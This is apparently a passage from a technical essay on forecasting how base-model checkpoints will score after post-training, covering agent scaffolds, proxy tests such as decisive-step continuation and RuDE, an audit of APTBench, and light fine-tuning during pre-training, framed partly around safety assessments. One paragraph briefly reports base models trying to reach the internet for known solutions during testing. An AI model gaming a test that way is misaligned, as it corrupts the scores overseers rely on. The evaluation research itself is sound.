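| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |
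| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |

None of the six models scored at the floor on any test, and their SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from 4% to 39%. The two scaffolds ranked the models similarly (ρ of about 0.89), but switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by three. A correction fitted with one scaffold would need refitting for the other.

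MiMo-V2.5 solved 59% of the bugs at least once in eight attempts, and 82 bugs every time. If it had a 37.7% chance on every bug, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once and probably none all eight times. The 37.7% average therefore combines many bugs that the model nearly always fixes with many that it nearly always fails. How well eight attempts forecast the post-trained score depends on what reinforcement learning adds.

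Two experiments on 100 randomly chosen bugs measured how much of the score comes from the protocol. The first varied the text format, and the second kept the best format and varied the number of opening steps.

| Protocol | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, three opening steps | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown, three opening steps | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML, three opening steps | 27.00% | 38.00% |
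| Markdown with XML, three opening steps | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown with XML, one opening step | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Markdown with XML, no opening steps | 24.00% | 28.00% |

With only 100 bugs, the gap of a few points between XML and the mixture could be partly due to chance, although the order is the same for both models. The gap between JSON and the mixture is far too large to be chance. JSON requires the model to put its reasoning inside a strict data structure, where a missing quotation mark can make the whole step unreadable. In the mixture, the reasoning is ordinary text, and tags mark where a command begins and ends.

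The opening steps added 9 points for one model and 14 for the other. Some of that gain comes from showing the model what a run looks like, but the opening may also point the model to the right part of the program, which is real help from a stronger model. Qin and colleagues checked that the openings did not give away the fix and stopped at three steps because longer openings began to reveal parts of it. When they had a different model write new openings, scores changed by three points or less.

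They also checked for cheating and found that base models tried to reach the internet in 0.6% of 24,000 runs. Even if every attempt that seemed to look for the known solution had succeeded, cheating would have added at most 0.23 points to any model's score.

### How the score changed during one training run

Qin and colleagues also followed their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of training, all before post-training, and ASAP worked on every checkpoint.

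| Stage | Main change | SWE-bench Verified at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better data, including questions and instructions, with a falling learning rate | 10.15% |
| 3 | Records of agents at work, and context raised from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | Context raised to 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | Context raised to 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

The model finished more attempts and wrote better fixes in stage 3, which helps to explain the jump. Format was no longer the main obstacle, since the share of turns that the scaffold could read had already risen from 89% to 99% during stage 2. The share of runs producing a patch (a set of code changes) that the test program could apply rose from 36% at the end of stage 2 to 64% at the end of stage 3. Among those runs, the success rate rose from 28% to 43%.

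It is not clear how much of the 17-point jump came from the agent records, because the team added them and lengthened the context at the same time. The stage 2 checkpoint had trained on passages of at most 8,000 tokens, and the team had to stretch its context artificially to fit the test. Some of the gain may come from the model being able to use a long record of its own work.

An experiment at NVIDIA separates the two better, although it measured scores only after SFT. Singhal and colleagues gave identical SFT to three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: one without midtraining, one with midtraining on ordinary software data, and one with midtraining on both software data and agent records. In OpenHands, the three scored 59.7%, 60.5% and 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so the agent records added three points there, and they added about ten on average over six scaffolds. Scores for the version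 without midtraining also varied much more by scaffold, from 42.1% in Codex to 59.7% in OpenHands.

The three points and the 17 are not directly comparable, because the NVIDIA models and data differ from Qin and colleagues' model. But SFT teaches many of the same habits as agent records do, so adding the records earlier probably raises the base score more than the final score. If so, a constant gain estimated before stage 3 would be too large after it, by an amount that would depend on the scaffold used for the final test.

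### How the gap looks after post-training

Qin and colleagues compared two of their base models with the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages of all runs, except in the row on failed tests, which presumably counts only runs in which a test failed.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
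| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted the result | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Produced no patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

The researchers warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, because only the base models used ASAP. The opening steps narrow the measured gap, but the unfamiliar format may widen it.

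With that caution, the table suggests why MiMo-V2.5 gained so much more. Its base version often kept exploring the program and never wrote a fix. When it did produce a patch, the patch was right 58% of the time, against 44% for the Qwen base model. If post-training had only reduced the share of runs without a patch and left patch quality unchanged, MiMo-V2.5 would have risen to about 57%, and that rise is more than half of its total gain. The same calculation takes the Qwen model only from 34% to 38%. These figures are probably too high, because the runs without a patch may have been on harder bugs. But they suggest it is useful to record how a checkpoint fails, because a model that writes good patches but often doesn't finish may gain more from post-training than its score implies.

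The post-trained Qwen model's score of 49.40% is doubtful. Only 52% of its runs ended in a submission, which suggests that many ran out of steps or got stuck. Yu and colleagues list 69.2% for the same model, which would mean that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained 35 points, not 15. Adding 35 to MiMo-V2.5's base score gives 72.7%, about one point below the actual 74%. So the 15-point correction may have been 21 points too low mostly because the post-trained Qwen model was tested under unfavourable conditions.

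Yu and colleagues' list also has a post-trained score for Gemma 4 26B, which makes three pairs with an ASAP base score:

| Model | Base, ASAP | Post-trained | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12% | 52.0% | 44.9 | 7.3 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 69.2% | 35.0 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 74.0% | 36.3 | 2.0 | 1.55 |

The scores come from different teams and scaffolds, and three pairs are too few to fit a correction. Still, they suggest a gap of roughly 35 to 45 points on SWE-bench Verified, even when the base model is measured carefully. They also show that low base scores remain a problem even when they are above the floor. Applying the Qwen model's gain in points to Gemma predicts 42%, which is 10 points too low, and applying its gain in log-odds predicts only 25%.

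A small fine-tuning experiment supports this. Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same SFT on 70,000 examples and tested them in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. The two weakest, Gemma and Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from about 7% to about 19%. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.85% to 24.60%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 34.23% to 37.47%. ASAP had apparently brought out most of what this SFT could in the two Qwen3.5 models, but had missed a good deal in the other two. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, which is encouraging, but this would happen by chance one time in 24.

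### Zeros in one study and 4% to 39% in the other

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models can't complete these tasks from start to finish, and say that scores typically stay at zero even with very many attempts. But the figures they tabulate are for single attempts. Within the same month, all of the base models that Qin and colleagues tested on the same benchmark scored above zero.

The two teams disagree less than they seem to. The only base model they both tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was also the only one that Yu and colleagues found above zero, at 20.2%. It solved 24% of a sample of 100 bugs in ASAP without any opening steps, which is the closer comparison. The four-point difference could easily be chance. The three opening steps account for most of the remaining gap to ASAP's full score.

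That leaves five models that scored zero in one study and did not appear in the other. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain their zeros. Their post-trained versions solved between 39% and 81% of the tasks, and all five base models solved some tasks when Yu and colleagues started them just before the decisive edit in another model's run.

The format is a much more likely cause of the near-zero scores. While preparing those later-starting tests, Yu and colleagues recorded how base models went wrong. In 48% of its responses, one model continued the record in prose when it should have taken an action, and more than half of those responses invented a tool's output or a message from the user. When the team wrote the first characters of each action for the model, the share of responses containing a readable action rose from 27% to 50% on eight tasks. Even at 50%, if one unreadable response ended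 the attempt, only about one attempt in a thousand would get through ten steps. In ASAP, 89% of turns from Qin and colleagues' own model were readable after its first training stage, before it had seen any agent records.

These rates come from different tasks and models, and Yu and colleagues measured theirs at a difficult point in the run, where the model had to produce the fix. The rates therefore can't show exactly why the five models failed from the start. But a failure rate near 50% per action would be enough on its own to produce scores of zero.

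Whether a base model can work in an unsuitable format probably depends on its training data. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only", but its model card also mentions training the special tokens that mark chat turns, to make later fine-tuning easier. If the 35-billion-parameter model was trained the same way, it had an advantage in any scaffold built around conversation. Yu and colleagues also attribute its 20.2% to familiarity with agent formats rather than better coding. Singhal and colleagues report that the pre-training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models contained almost no agent interactions. That could help explain the three Nemotron zeros, though not necessarily the two from DeepSeek.

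But a model can score above zero without agent data. Qin and colleagues' model scored 10.15% at the end of stage 2, when it had been trained on questions and instructions but no agent records. ASAP would probably raise at least some of the five models above zero too. The direct test would be to run ASAP on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model and the Nemotron models, and to run MiMo-V2.5 in the scaffold that produced the zeros.

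Until someone does that, a zero from an ordinary scaffold should carry almost no weight in a safety assessment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 0.0% to 80.6%, and a checkpoint that never completes a simulated cyberattack could show a similar gain. The logs from the failed runs are more useful than the score. If the scaffold could read only half of the checkpoint's actions, the test needs to be fixed before anyone draws a conclusion. If nearly all the actions were readable and the checkpoint never got past the first stage of the attack, the zero is evidence of a current limitation, although later training could remove it.

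## Tests that a base model can take in place of the real task

When a checkpoint solves none of the real tasks, a developer can give it a proxy test, which is easier but draws on some of the same skills. A proxy score means little alone, so researchers first give the test to several base models whose post-trained scores on the real tasks they already know. If the models that do better on the proxy also do better after post-training, a new checkpoint's proxy score shows roughly where it would rank among them after post-training.

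Yu and colleagues, whose end-to-end tests produced the five zeros on SWE-bench Verified, built three proxies for coding agents. A base model that can't complete a 30-step repair may still recognise or write the edit that fixes the bug if another model has already done the earlier steps. Yu and colleagues also assume that post-training mostly strengthens behaviour that the base model already has some probability of producing. If so, a promising checkpoint should give the right edit more probability than a weak one does, even when neither would complete the whole task.

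### Finding the step that fixes the bug

The method starts with a successful run by a strong post-trained model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3). The researchers replay the run in a fresh copy of the program and look for the first step at which the task's own tests pass. They call it the decisive step, T*:

T* = the smallest T for which V(P_T) = 1

P_T is the combined patch after step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Running the tests is slow, so the search halves the range of possible steps each time. If the tests pass at a step in the middle of the range, the decisive step is there or earlier, and if they fail, it is later. A run with 32 code changes needs about six rounds of testing instead of up to 32. This method assumes that the tests keep passing once they have passed, which may not hold if an agent fixes a bug, breaks the program again and repairs it.

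The prompt contains everything before the decisive step, so every base model starts from the same point, where a single action is known to be enough.

### Three tests at the same point

The simplest test measures how much probability the model gives to the successful action, in bits per byte (lower is better). It applies the earlier formula only to the tokens and bytes of that action. It skips the brackets and labels of the tool call, because an unfamiliar format would otherwise worsen the score of a model that programs well.

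On runs from SWE-Pro, a set of long coding tasks, Nemotron-Nano scored 0.149 bits per byte and Nemotron-Super scored 0.100. For a 200-byte action, that is about 30 bits for Nano and 20 for Super, which means Nano gives the action a probability of about one in a billion and Super about one in a million. Neither model would write that exact action in a normal test, so pass/fail scores would miss the difference between them, but it is easy to measure from the probabilities.

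A low score doesn't prove that a model can identify which action works, since changing one character can break a fix without changing its probability much. In the second test, the model therefore chooses which of four actions solves the task. One is the successful action, and the other three are attempts by other models from the same point that failed the task's tests. The model may reason for up to 1,000 tokens before the researchers compare the probabilities of the answer letters. They show each question four times with the letters rotated and average the results, so that a bias toward "A" cancels out.

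The test predicts post-trained scores better when the model sees the options together. The rank correlation with those scores was 0.867 for the joint question, compared with 0.665 when the researchers scored each action separately and took the one with the lowest bits per byte. A slight floor effect remains. On 756 questions from DeepSWE, a separate set of long tasks in several programming languages, the best model got 50.8% and Nemotron-Nano got 28.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

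In the third test, the model takes over at the decisive step and has up to three actions to write the fix. Any fix that passes the task's own tests counts, even if it looks nothing like the original. The score is pass@K, the share of tasks solved at least once in K attempts. Nemotron-Nano, which had solved no tasks when it started from the beginning, solved 26.5% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in 16 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 77.6%.

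All three tests leave out most of an agent's work, because another model has already found the right file and ruled out the wrong ideas. Qin and colleagues' ASAP protocol runs the whole task, so they could see that MiMo-V2.5 tended to explore without ever writing a fix. These three tests would hardly show that behavior.

### How well the tests ranked ten models

Yu and colleagues compared the proxy scores of ten base models with the scores of their post-trained versions. The table gives Spearman's ρ, with the sign reversed for bits per byte so that a positive number always means agreement. SWE-bench Multilingual has similar tasks in nine programming languages.

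| Test of the base model | Source of the runs | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | DeepSWE | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Multiple choice | DeepSWE | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | DeepSWE | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Bits per byte | SWE-bench Verified | 0.915 | | |
| Multiple choice | SWE-bench Verified | 0.903 | | 0.900 |
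| Continuation, 16 attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 0.988 | | 0.875 |
| RepoBench (completing a line with code from other files) | | 0.830 | | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | | 0.758 | | 0.523 |
| MBPP (short Python functions) | | 0.091 | | 0.036 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | | −0.394 | | −0.571 |

The continuation test's ρ is 0.988 because it put only two neighbouring models, Kimi K2 and Nemotron-Ultra, in the wrong order. Their post-trained scores differ by 0.6 points.

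HumanEval and MBPP are close to useless for predicting how well a base model will perform as an agent after post-training. On MBPP, all ten models scored between 67% and 86%, while their post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from 39% to 81%. Nearly all current base models can write a short function, so small differences in the score have little to do with which models make good agents. RepoBench was a much better predictor, even though it involves no agent.

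Ten models are a small sample. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.99 for the ρ of 0.964, and about 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench's 0.830. For HumanEval the interval runs from −0.83 to 0.33, so its negative sign may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the models are related; three are Nemotrons and two are DeepSeek-V4s. The best figures also come from trying several test settings on the same ten models. For instance, scoring every step of the run gave a ρ of 0.915, and scoring only the decisive step gave 0.964. More attempts didn't always help. With 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, the strongest models solved over 80% of the tasks and became hard to separate, and ρ fell from 0.988 to 0.906.

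Still, all three tests did well on two sets of tasks, and using runs from SWE-Pro, they also ranked three of the models correctly after identical SFT. I expect the correlations to be lower on ten new models, but not drastically lower.

### Recognising the better of two answers

A coding task comes with tests that decide whether an action worked, but medical advice and fiction don't. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced the tests with checklists in RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), the method they describe in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*.

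For each question, Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer that meets every item on a checklist, and GPT-4.1 checks it. Gemini then writes a second answer of about the same length that breaks between one and five chosen items and meets all the others. In a question about treating cardiac arrest, the spoiled answer might wrongly recommend one drug in place of another and be sound in every other respect. The base model's score is

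score = share of pairs in which P(good answer | question) > P(spoiled answer | question)

In practice, RuDE gives the model two solved examples, then has it choose between the two answers, labelled A and B. This makes RuDE closer to Yu and colleagues' multiple-choice test than the formula suggests.

Li and colleagues made 28,683 pairs from four existing tests, which cover medical advice, legal and financial work, complex instructions and creative writing, and gave the pairs to 16 base models of between 4 billion and a trillion parameters. A base model's score on the pairs, called its RuDE score, had a Pearson correlation of about 0.9 with its tuned version's score on the original test. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A model can know a lot of medicine and still be bad at giving a patient a complete and careful answer, and base scores on MMLU and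 similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with tuned scores on HealthBench, the medical test.

The spoiled answers have to be made carefully. In one trial, a model rewrote only the passage that a checklist item referred to, which left visible seams in the text. Two Qwen3 base models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, scored 79.2% and 80.6%, presumably by spotting the seams. With the full procedure, they averaged 61.5% and 70.9%.

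Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% over thousands of pairs, even with the most heavily spoiled answers, although guessing between two answers should give 50%. Li and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely cause is that the model often failed to give a readable letter and the program marked it wrong. If so, RuDE partly measures how well a base model handles the question format, and a checkpoint could gain several points just by learning to answer "A" or "B".

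A small reinforcement learning experiment supports the method. Li and colleagues trained three base models on HealthBench for 200 steps, and the models' final ranking matched their ranking by RuDE score. RuDE correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B. But three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The researchers also accept that a model may recognise a good answer but be unable to write one, so they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good post-trained performance.

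### A faulty test that still ranks models well

A year before ASAP, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) had already turned records of successful work into questions for base models. It was motivated by the finding that six models with nearly equal MMLU scores (86% to 88%) differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

APTBench has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on research with web search. Some questions show the first steps of a run and ask for the best next plan or the exact next command. Others ask the model to find the faulty lines in a file or choose the patch that fixes them. APTBench takes questions from many points in a run, whereas Yu and colleagues look for the one step at which the tests pass. Another language model wrote or altered many of APTBench's wrong options.

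Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions, using AI agents and in some cases running the code. They judged 727 (43.2%) invalid, meaning the official answer was wrong or another option was equally right.

| Type of question | Questions checked | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes the bug | 232 | 27.2% |
| Choose the next plan | 243 | 33.3% |
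| Choose the patch that tests for the bug | 1,060 | 42.5% |
| Choose the solution to an installation error | 147 | 90.5% |

In one question, options A and C were the same sentence, but only A counted as correct. In another, someone asked how a dataset was processed, and the official answer was to reinstall a software package. The auditors were promoting a rival test, and a different team might have been more lenient, but both questions would fail any reasonable standard.

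These tests can have format problems too. GLM-4.5 scored 0.00% on writing the next command in a bug fix, while a smaller model from the same family scored 26.97%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why the larger model got every command wrong, so the answer format would be the first thing to check, as with the zeros on SWE-bench Verified.

Despite its many bad questions, APTBench correlated strongly with post-trained scores when Yu and colleagues ran it on their own ten models. Its software average had a ρ of 0.879 with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores, and its web research average had 0.903. Even its installation-error questions, nine in ten of them invalid, reached 0.770. Yu and colleagues' own multiple-choice test, in which every option has been checked by running it, reached 0.867 with DeepSWE runs and 0.903 with SWE-bench Verified runs.

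Bad questions add noise, but the noise averages out over enough questions. Stronger models may also be better at guessing which option the question writer had in mind, whether or not it is right. And the ten models differ so much in overall quality that many tests will rank them roughly correctly. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a proxy measures the intended skill. This matters a great deal for mid-run scores, because two checkpoints of one run don't differ as much in overall quality.

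### Do proxies work within a single run?

The most direct evidence on this is discouraging. While developing their midtraining recipe, Singhal and colleagues tracked four proxies: bits per byte on decisive steps from DeepSWE, bits per byte on whole code repositories, RepoBench, and LoCoDiff, in which a model reads a file's history of changes and writes out its final version. All four improved during midtraining, but they didn't follow the post-trained results closely enough to help the team choose between recipes, so the team compared recipes using short, identical SFT runs instead. Several of the researchers, including Singhal, worked on both papers. They found that bits per byte on decisive steps was the best of the bits-per-byte measures they tried on agent runs, but they still didn't rely on it to choose between recipes.

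An obvious explanation is that proxies can separate very different models but not neighbouring checkpoints. Yu and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this. Their ten models make 45 pairs, and in seven of them the post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores are within three points of each other. The table counts the pairs that each test ordered correctly, with ties counted as misses.

| Test of the base model | Close pairs in the right order (of 7) | Other pairs in the right order (of 38) |
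|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, DeepSWE | 4 | 35 |
| Multiple choice, SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 36 |
| Continuation, DeepSWE, 32 attempts | 5 | 36 |
| Continuation, SWE-bench Verified, 16 attempts | 6 | 38 |

On the close pairs, the multiple-choice test was hardly better than guessing, which would get three or four right. The continuation test did better. Some of the misses may not reflect a flaw in the proxy, because a difference of one or two points between post-trained scores from different companies could be noise.

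A short calculation shows how much the spread of the models matters. Suppose that a proxy, converted to points, equals the post-trained score plus a random error. Then

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

where r is the Pearson correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the post-trained scores and ε is that of the error. Across the ten models σ is 13.4 points, and bits per byte on decisive steps had an r of 0.965, which implies an error of about 3.6 points. Singhal and colleagues' main run has five checkpoints with SWE-bench Verified scores after SFT, and there σ is only 1.6 points. With the same error, r would drop to about 0.4. That is probably too pessimistic, because part of the 3.6 points comes from differences between companies' post-training, which checkpoints of one run don't have. But a proxy could lose most of its apparent power in this way without getting any less accurate.

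So closeness explains a good deal. It doesn't explain everything, as the changes over that run show:

| Measure | Change over the first 100 billion tokens | Change over the next 400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on decisive steps (lower is better) | −0.027 | −0.004 |
| LoCoDiff, files reproduced exactly | +21.5 points | +5.3 points |
| RepoBench | +1.1 points | +1.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified after SFT | +3.4 points | +0.4 points |
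| SWE-bench Multilingual after SFT | +1.6 points | +5.4 points |

Bits per byte tracked SWE-bench Verified closely, with most of the progress early and very little later. But most of the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual came in the later period, when bits per byte had almost stopped moving. That 5.4-point gain is well above the run-to-run noise of one or two points, so bits per byte failed to reflect a real improvement, even though its correlation across the ten models was highest on this benchmark, at 0.976.

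The other likely cause is that midtraining can directly teach the skill a proxy tests. In a comparison of two short runs of 10 billion tokens, a model trained without records of code changes reproduced 1.3% of the LoCoDiff files exactly. When such records made up half of the data, the figure was 29.8%, higher than the 26.8% from the full recipe after 500 billion tokens. A team that chose its data by LoCoDiff would have preferred the short run with code changes to the full recipe, though nothing suggests that it would make the better agent. Bits per byte on agent runs could mislead in the same way, since a checkpoint that has just trained on agent runs will predict them better. I would trust proxies least for comparing checkpoints trained on different data, which is the comparison developers most want to make.

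Other results show that proxies can work within a run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports an average ρ of 0.84 between selected proxies and accuracy on five tests, across post-training checkpoints of a single Olmo 3 model. This is easier than predicting accuracy after further training, because the proxy and the accuracy describe the same checkpoint. *No Second Run* reports rank correlations across checkpoints of one run of 0.796 for ordinary base scores and 0.438 for scores after light fine-tuning. Both scores can help detect a run that has gone badly wrong, but a correlation of 0.438 is too weak for choosing between two similar checkpoints.

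### An order is not a number of points

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't give a correction, because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. In the continuation test on DeepSWE, for example, GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 4 26B both solved 10.8% of the tasks within 32 attempts. After post-training, they scored fairly close together on SWE-bench Verified (57.6% and 52.0%) but 26 points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual (43.2% and 17.3%), even though the test's ρ on Multilingual was 0.945.

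A developer also can't safely use the differences between other models to predict how many points a fall in bits per byte will add. Between Nemotron-Nano and Nemotron-Super, bits per byte on decisive steps fell by 0.049 and the post-trained SWE-bench Verified score rose by 21.7 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.027 in the first part of Singhal and colleagues' run should have added about 12 points, but it added 3.4. An error of that size would make a forecast useless, although the comparison is loose because the two bits-per-byte figures come from different sets of runs and the models had different post-training.

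Gains are generally harder to predict than final scores. In Duan's study of competition maths, the best signal from the base model correlated only 0.36 with the gain on each problem for one starting model, and 0.17 for the other. An earlier post-trained version was a better guide in that study, but a checkpoint in the middle of a new pre-training run doesn't have one.

A proxy can place a checkpoint between models that have already been through post-training. Suppose a checkpoint solves 54% of the SWE-bench Verified continuations within 16 attempts. That is between Nemotron-Super at 50.0% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 57.2%, whose post-trained versions score 60.5% and 69.2%. If the developer plans similar post-training, a first guess in the sixties would be reasonable, though the final score could fall outside that range.

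Proxy tests stop working at the frontier, where the safety questions are most pressing. If a checkpoint beats every reference model, the proxy gives no upper limit on what the checkpoint will do after post-training. Yu and colleagues' method needs a successful run to replay, so for an attack that no AI system has yet carried out, the developer would have to build the test from records of human experts doing the work.

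## Fine-tuning a checkpoint briefly before testing it

A team can also do a small amount of post-training and measure the result, rather than use proxies to predict the effect. The team copies the checkpoint, gives the copy a short, fixed round of SFT and runs the tests it would run on a finished model, while pre-training continues from the original. The tuned copy will usually answer a question instead of writing more questions, so the team can use tests that don't work reliably on a base model.

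The recipe has to stay the same for every checkpoint, including the examples, the number of passes through them (epochs), the learning rate and the test settings. If it changes during the run, nobody can tell whether a better score came from more pre-training or from the new recipe.

### The 801-30B checkpoints

*No Second Run* gives the most detailed account of this method in a large run. Its SFT mix contains 6.33 billion tokens: about 2 billion each of maths, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction following. One epoch is about 0.05% of the 11.8 trillion tokens in the whole run. The developers fine-tuned 23 checkpoints, some for two epochs, and in total this used about 2% as many tokens as the run itself.

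To check the recipe, they also applied it to the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. After one epoch, the model scored higher than Qwen's own post-trained version on 10 of 13 tests. A light recipe can therefore match a developer's full post-training on ordinary tests, although the Qwen version dates from 2025 and the newer SFT data may have been better.

The base scores of the 801-30B checkpoints had two long flat stretches:

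| Pre-training tokens | Base average, start and end | Average after SFT, start and end | SFT epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7.0 trillion | 60.96 to 60.76 | 65.34 to 66.83 | 2 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | 64.59 to 65.21 | 70.54 to 72.93 | 1 |

While the base scores barely moved, the post-SFT scores rose by 1.49 and 2.39 points.

These rises are probably real, even though the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, because the post-SFT scores scatter by only 0.3 to 0.4 points around a steady upward trend. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints are less reliable. Near the end of the run, the score fell from 72.53 to 72.04 and then rose to 72.93, but there is no reason to think the middle checkpoint was worse.

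It is less certain that fine-tuning made the progress visible. The base average covers 22 tests, many of them fairly easy questions about science and common sense. The 13 post-SFT tests seem to be the suite that the developers later used for the finished model, which includes competition maths and programming. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, so the choice of tests may explain part of the difference. The two rows of the table also can't be joined into one curve, because the earlier checkpoints got two epochs of fine-tuning, as they were worse at following instructions, and the training data changed between the stretches.

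The rank correlation between base and post-SFT scores was 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for 10 later ones. Even the higher figure overstates how well the base score predicts the post-SFT score, because it comes mostly from the contrast between the very early checkpoints in that group and the rest. Among the six checkpoints in the first flat stretch, the correlation was −0.55. Six checkpoints are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but the base score would not have helped a team choose among them.

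Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained gives a correlation of 0.96 with the post-SFT scores in both groups. While a run is going steadily, the token count therefore predicts those scores better than the base average does. Light fine-tuning is most useful when something may have gone wrong or the data have changed, because it can show a departure from the trend.

Brief fine-tuning doesn't correct for the pre-training still to come. All 23 checkpoints came from the first 11.5 trillion tokens, when the model trained on passages of 4,096 tokens at a constant learning rate. In the last 300 billion tokens, the developers lengthened the passages to 262,144 tokens, added agent records and lowered the learning rate. The finished base model averaged 81.34 after SFT. If that average covers the same 13 tests, as its name suggests, the last 2.5% of the run added more than 8 points, over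 three times the gain from the previous 3.4 trillion tokens. Some of this may come from test settings that favour a model with a long context, but a forecast made at 11.5 trillion tokens by extending the trend would have been much too low.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

A single post-SFT score depends on when the fine-tuning stops. The 801-30B developers therefore also tested models at several points during SFT and fitted a learning curve:

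s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

N is the number of SFT steps and N₀ is the step at which the first test took place. The intercept b is the fitted score at that point, and k is the number of points gained each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The formula can also be turned round to estimate how many steps a model needs to reach a target score s*:

N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b)/k)

They fine-tuned their model and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same SFT data and compared the two. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Pro contains long coding tasks.

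| Test | Model | First score | k | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 801-30B | 31.32 (step 55) | 8.62 | 48.65 (step 3,485) |
| BFCL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.04 (step 55) | 3.33 | 46.26 (step 3,485) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 801-30B | 26.95 (step 30) | 9.15 | 43.37 (step 1,922) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 (step 30) | 5.03 | 8.76 (step 1,922) |

On BFCL, a test after 55 steps would have favored the wrong model, because 801-30B started almost 9 points behind and finished ahead. Scores after a very short SFT run may mostly reflect how familiar the base model already was with the task format.

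The curve is a rough summary and can give a poor estimate of when one model will overtake another. If b is set to the first measured score, the two BFCL lines cross after about 2,450 steps, but 801-30B led at every shared test from step 697 onwards. The formula also fails for scores near zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero on SWE-bench Pro in its first three tests, up to step 120, and a curve fitted to those three points would have stayed at zero at every later step. For high scores, the problem is that the curve rises without limit, while no score can go above 100%.

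The obvious way to use the curve for a mid-run correction would be to fit b and k for every checkpoint and see whether k grows during pre-training. This would add little work, since the team can save copies during the SFT it is already doing. The curve's developers used it only to compare different models and left its use within a run to future work.

### What a light recipe leaves out

Yu and colleagues, who built the decisive-step proxies, compared light fine-tuning with full post-training more directly. They gave three base models the same 1,000 steps of SFT (16.8 billion tokens) and tested them on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold. For full post-training, they used the public scores of the developers' own post-trained versions.

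| Base model | After identical SFT | Public version | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% | 10.3 points |
| Nemotron-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% | 8.0 points |

Light fine-tuning recovered most of the final score and most of the differences between the models. When Yu and colleagues tested the two Nemotron base models without fine-tuning, both scored 0.0%, so the base scores could not be used to predict that one would end up more than 20 points ahead of the other.

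The shortfall is also fairly constant, at 7 to 10 points. If we predicted each model's public score by adding the average shortfall of the other two to its post-SFT score, the largest error would be 2.6 points, compared with around 20 points for some corrections that start from a base score. This is encouraging, but there are only three models, and two come from the same company and probably had similar post-training. The public scores also come from different scaffolds, so the shortfall reflects differences in testing as well as missing training.

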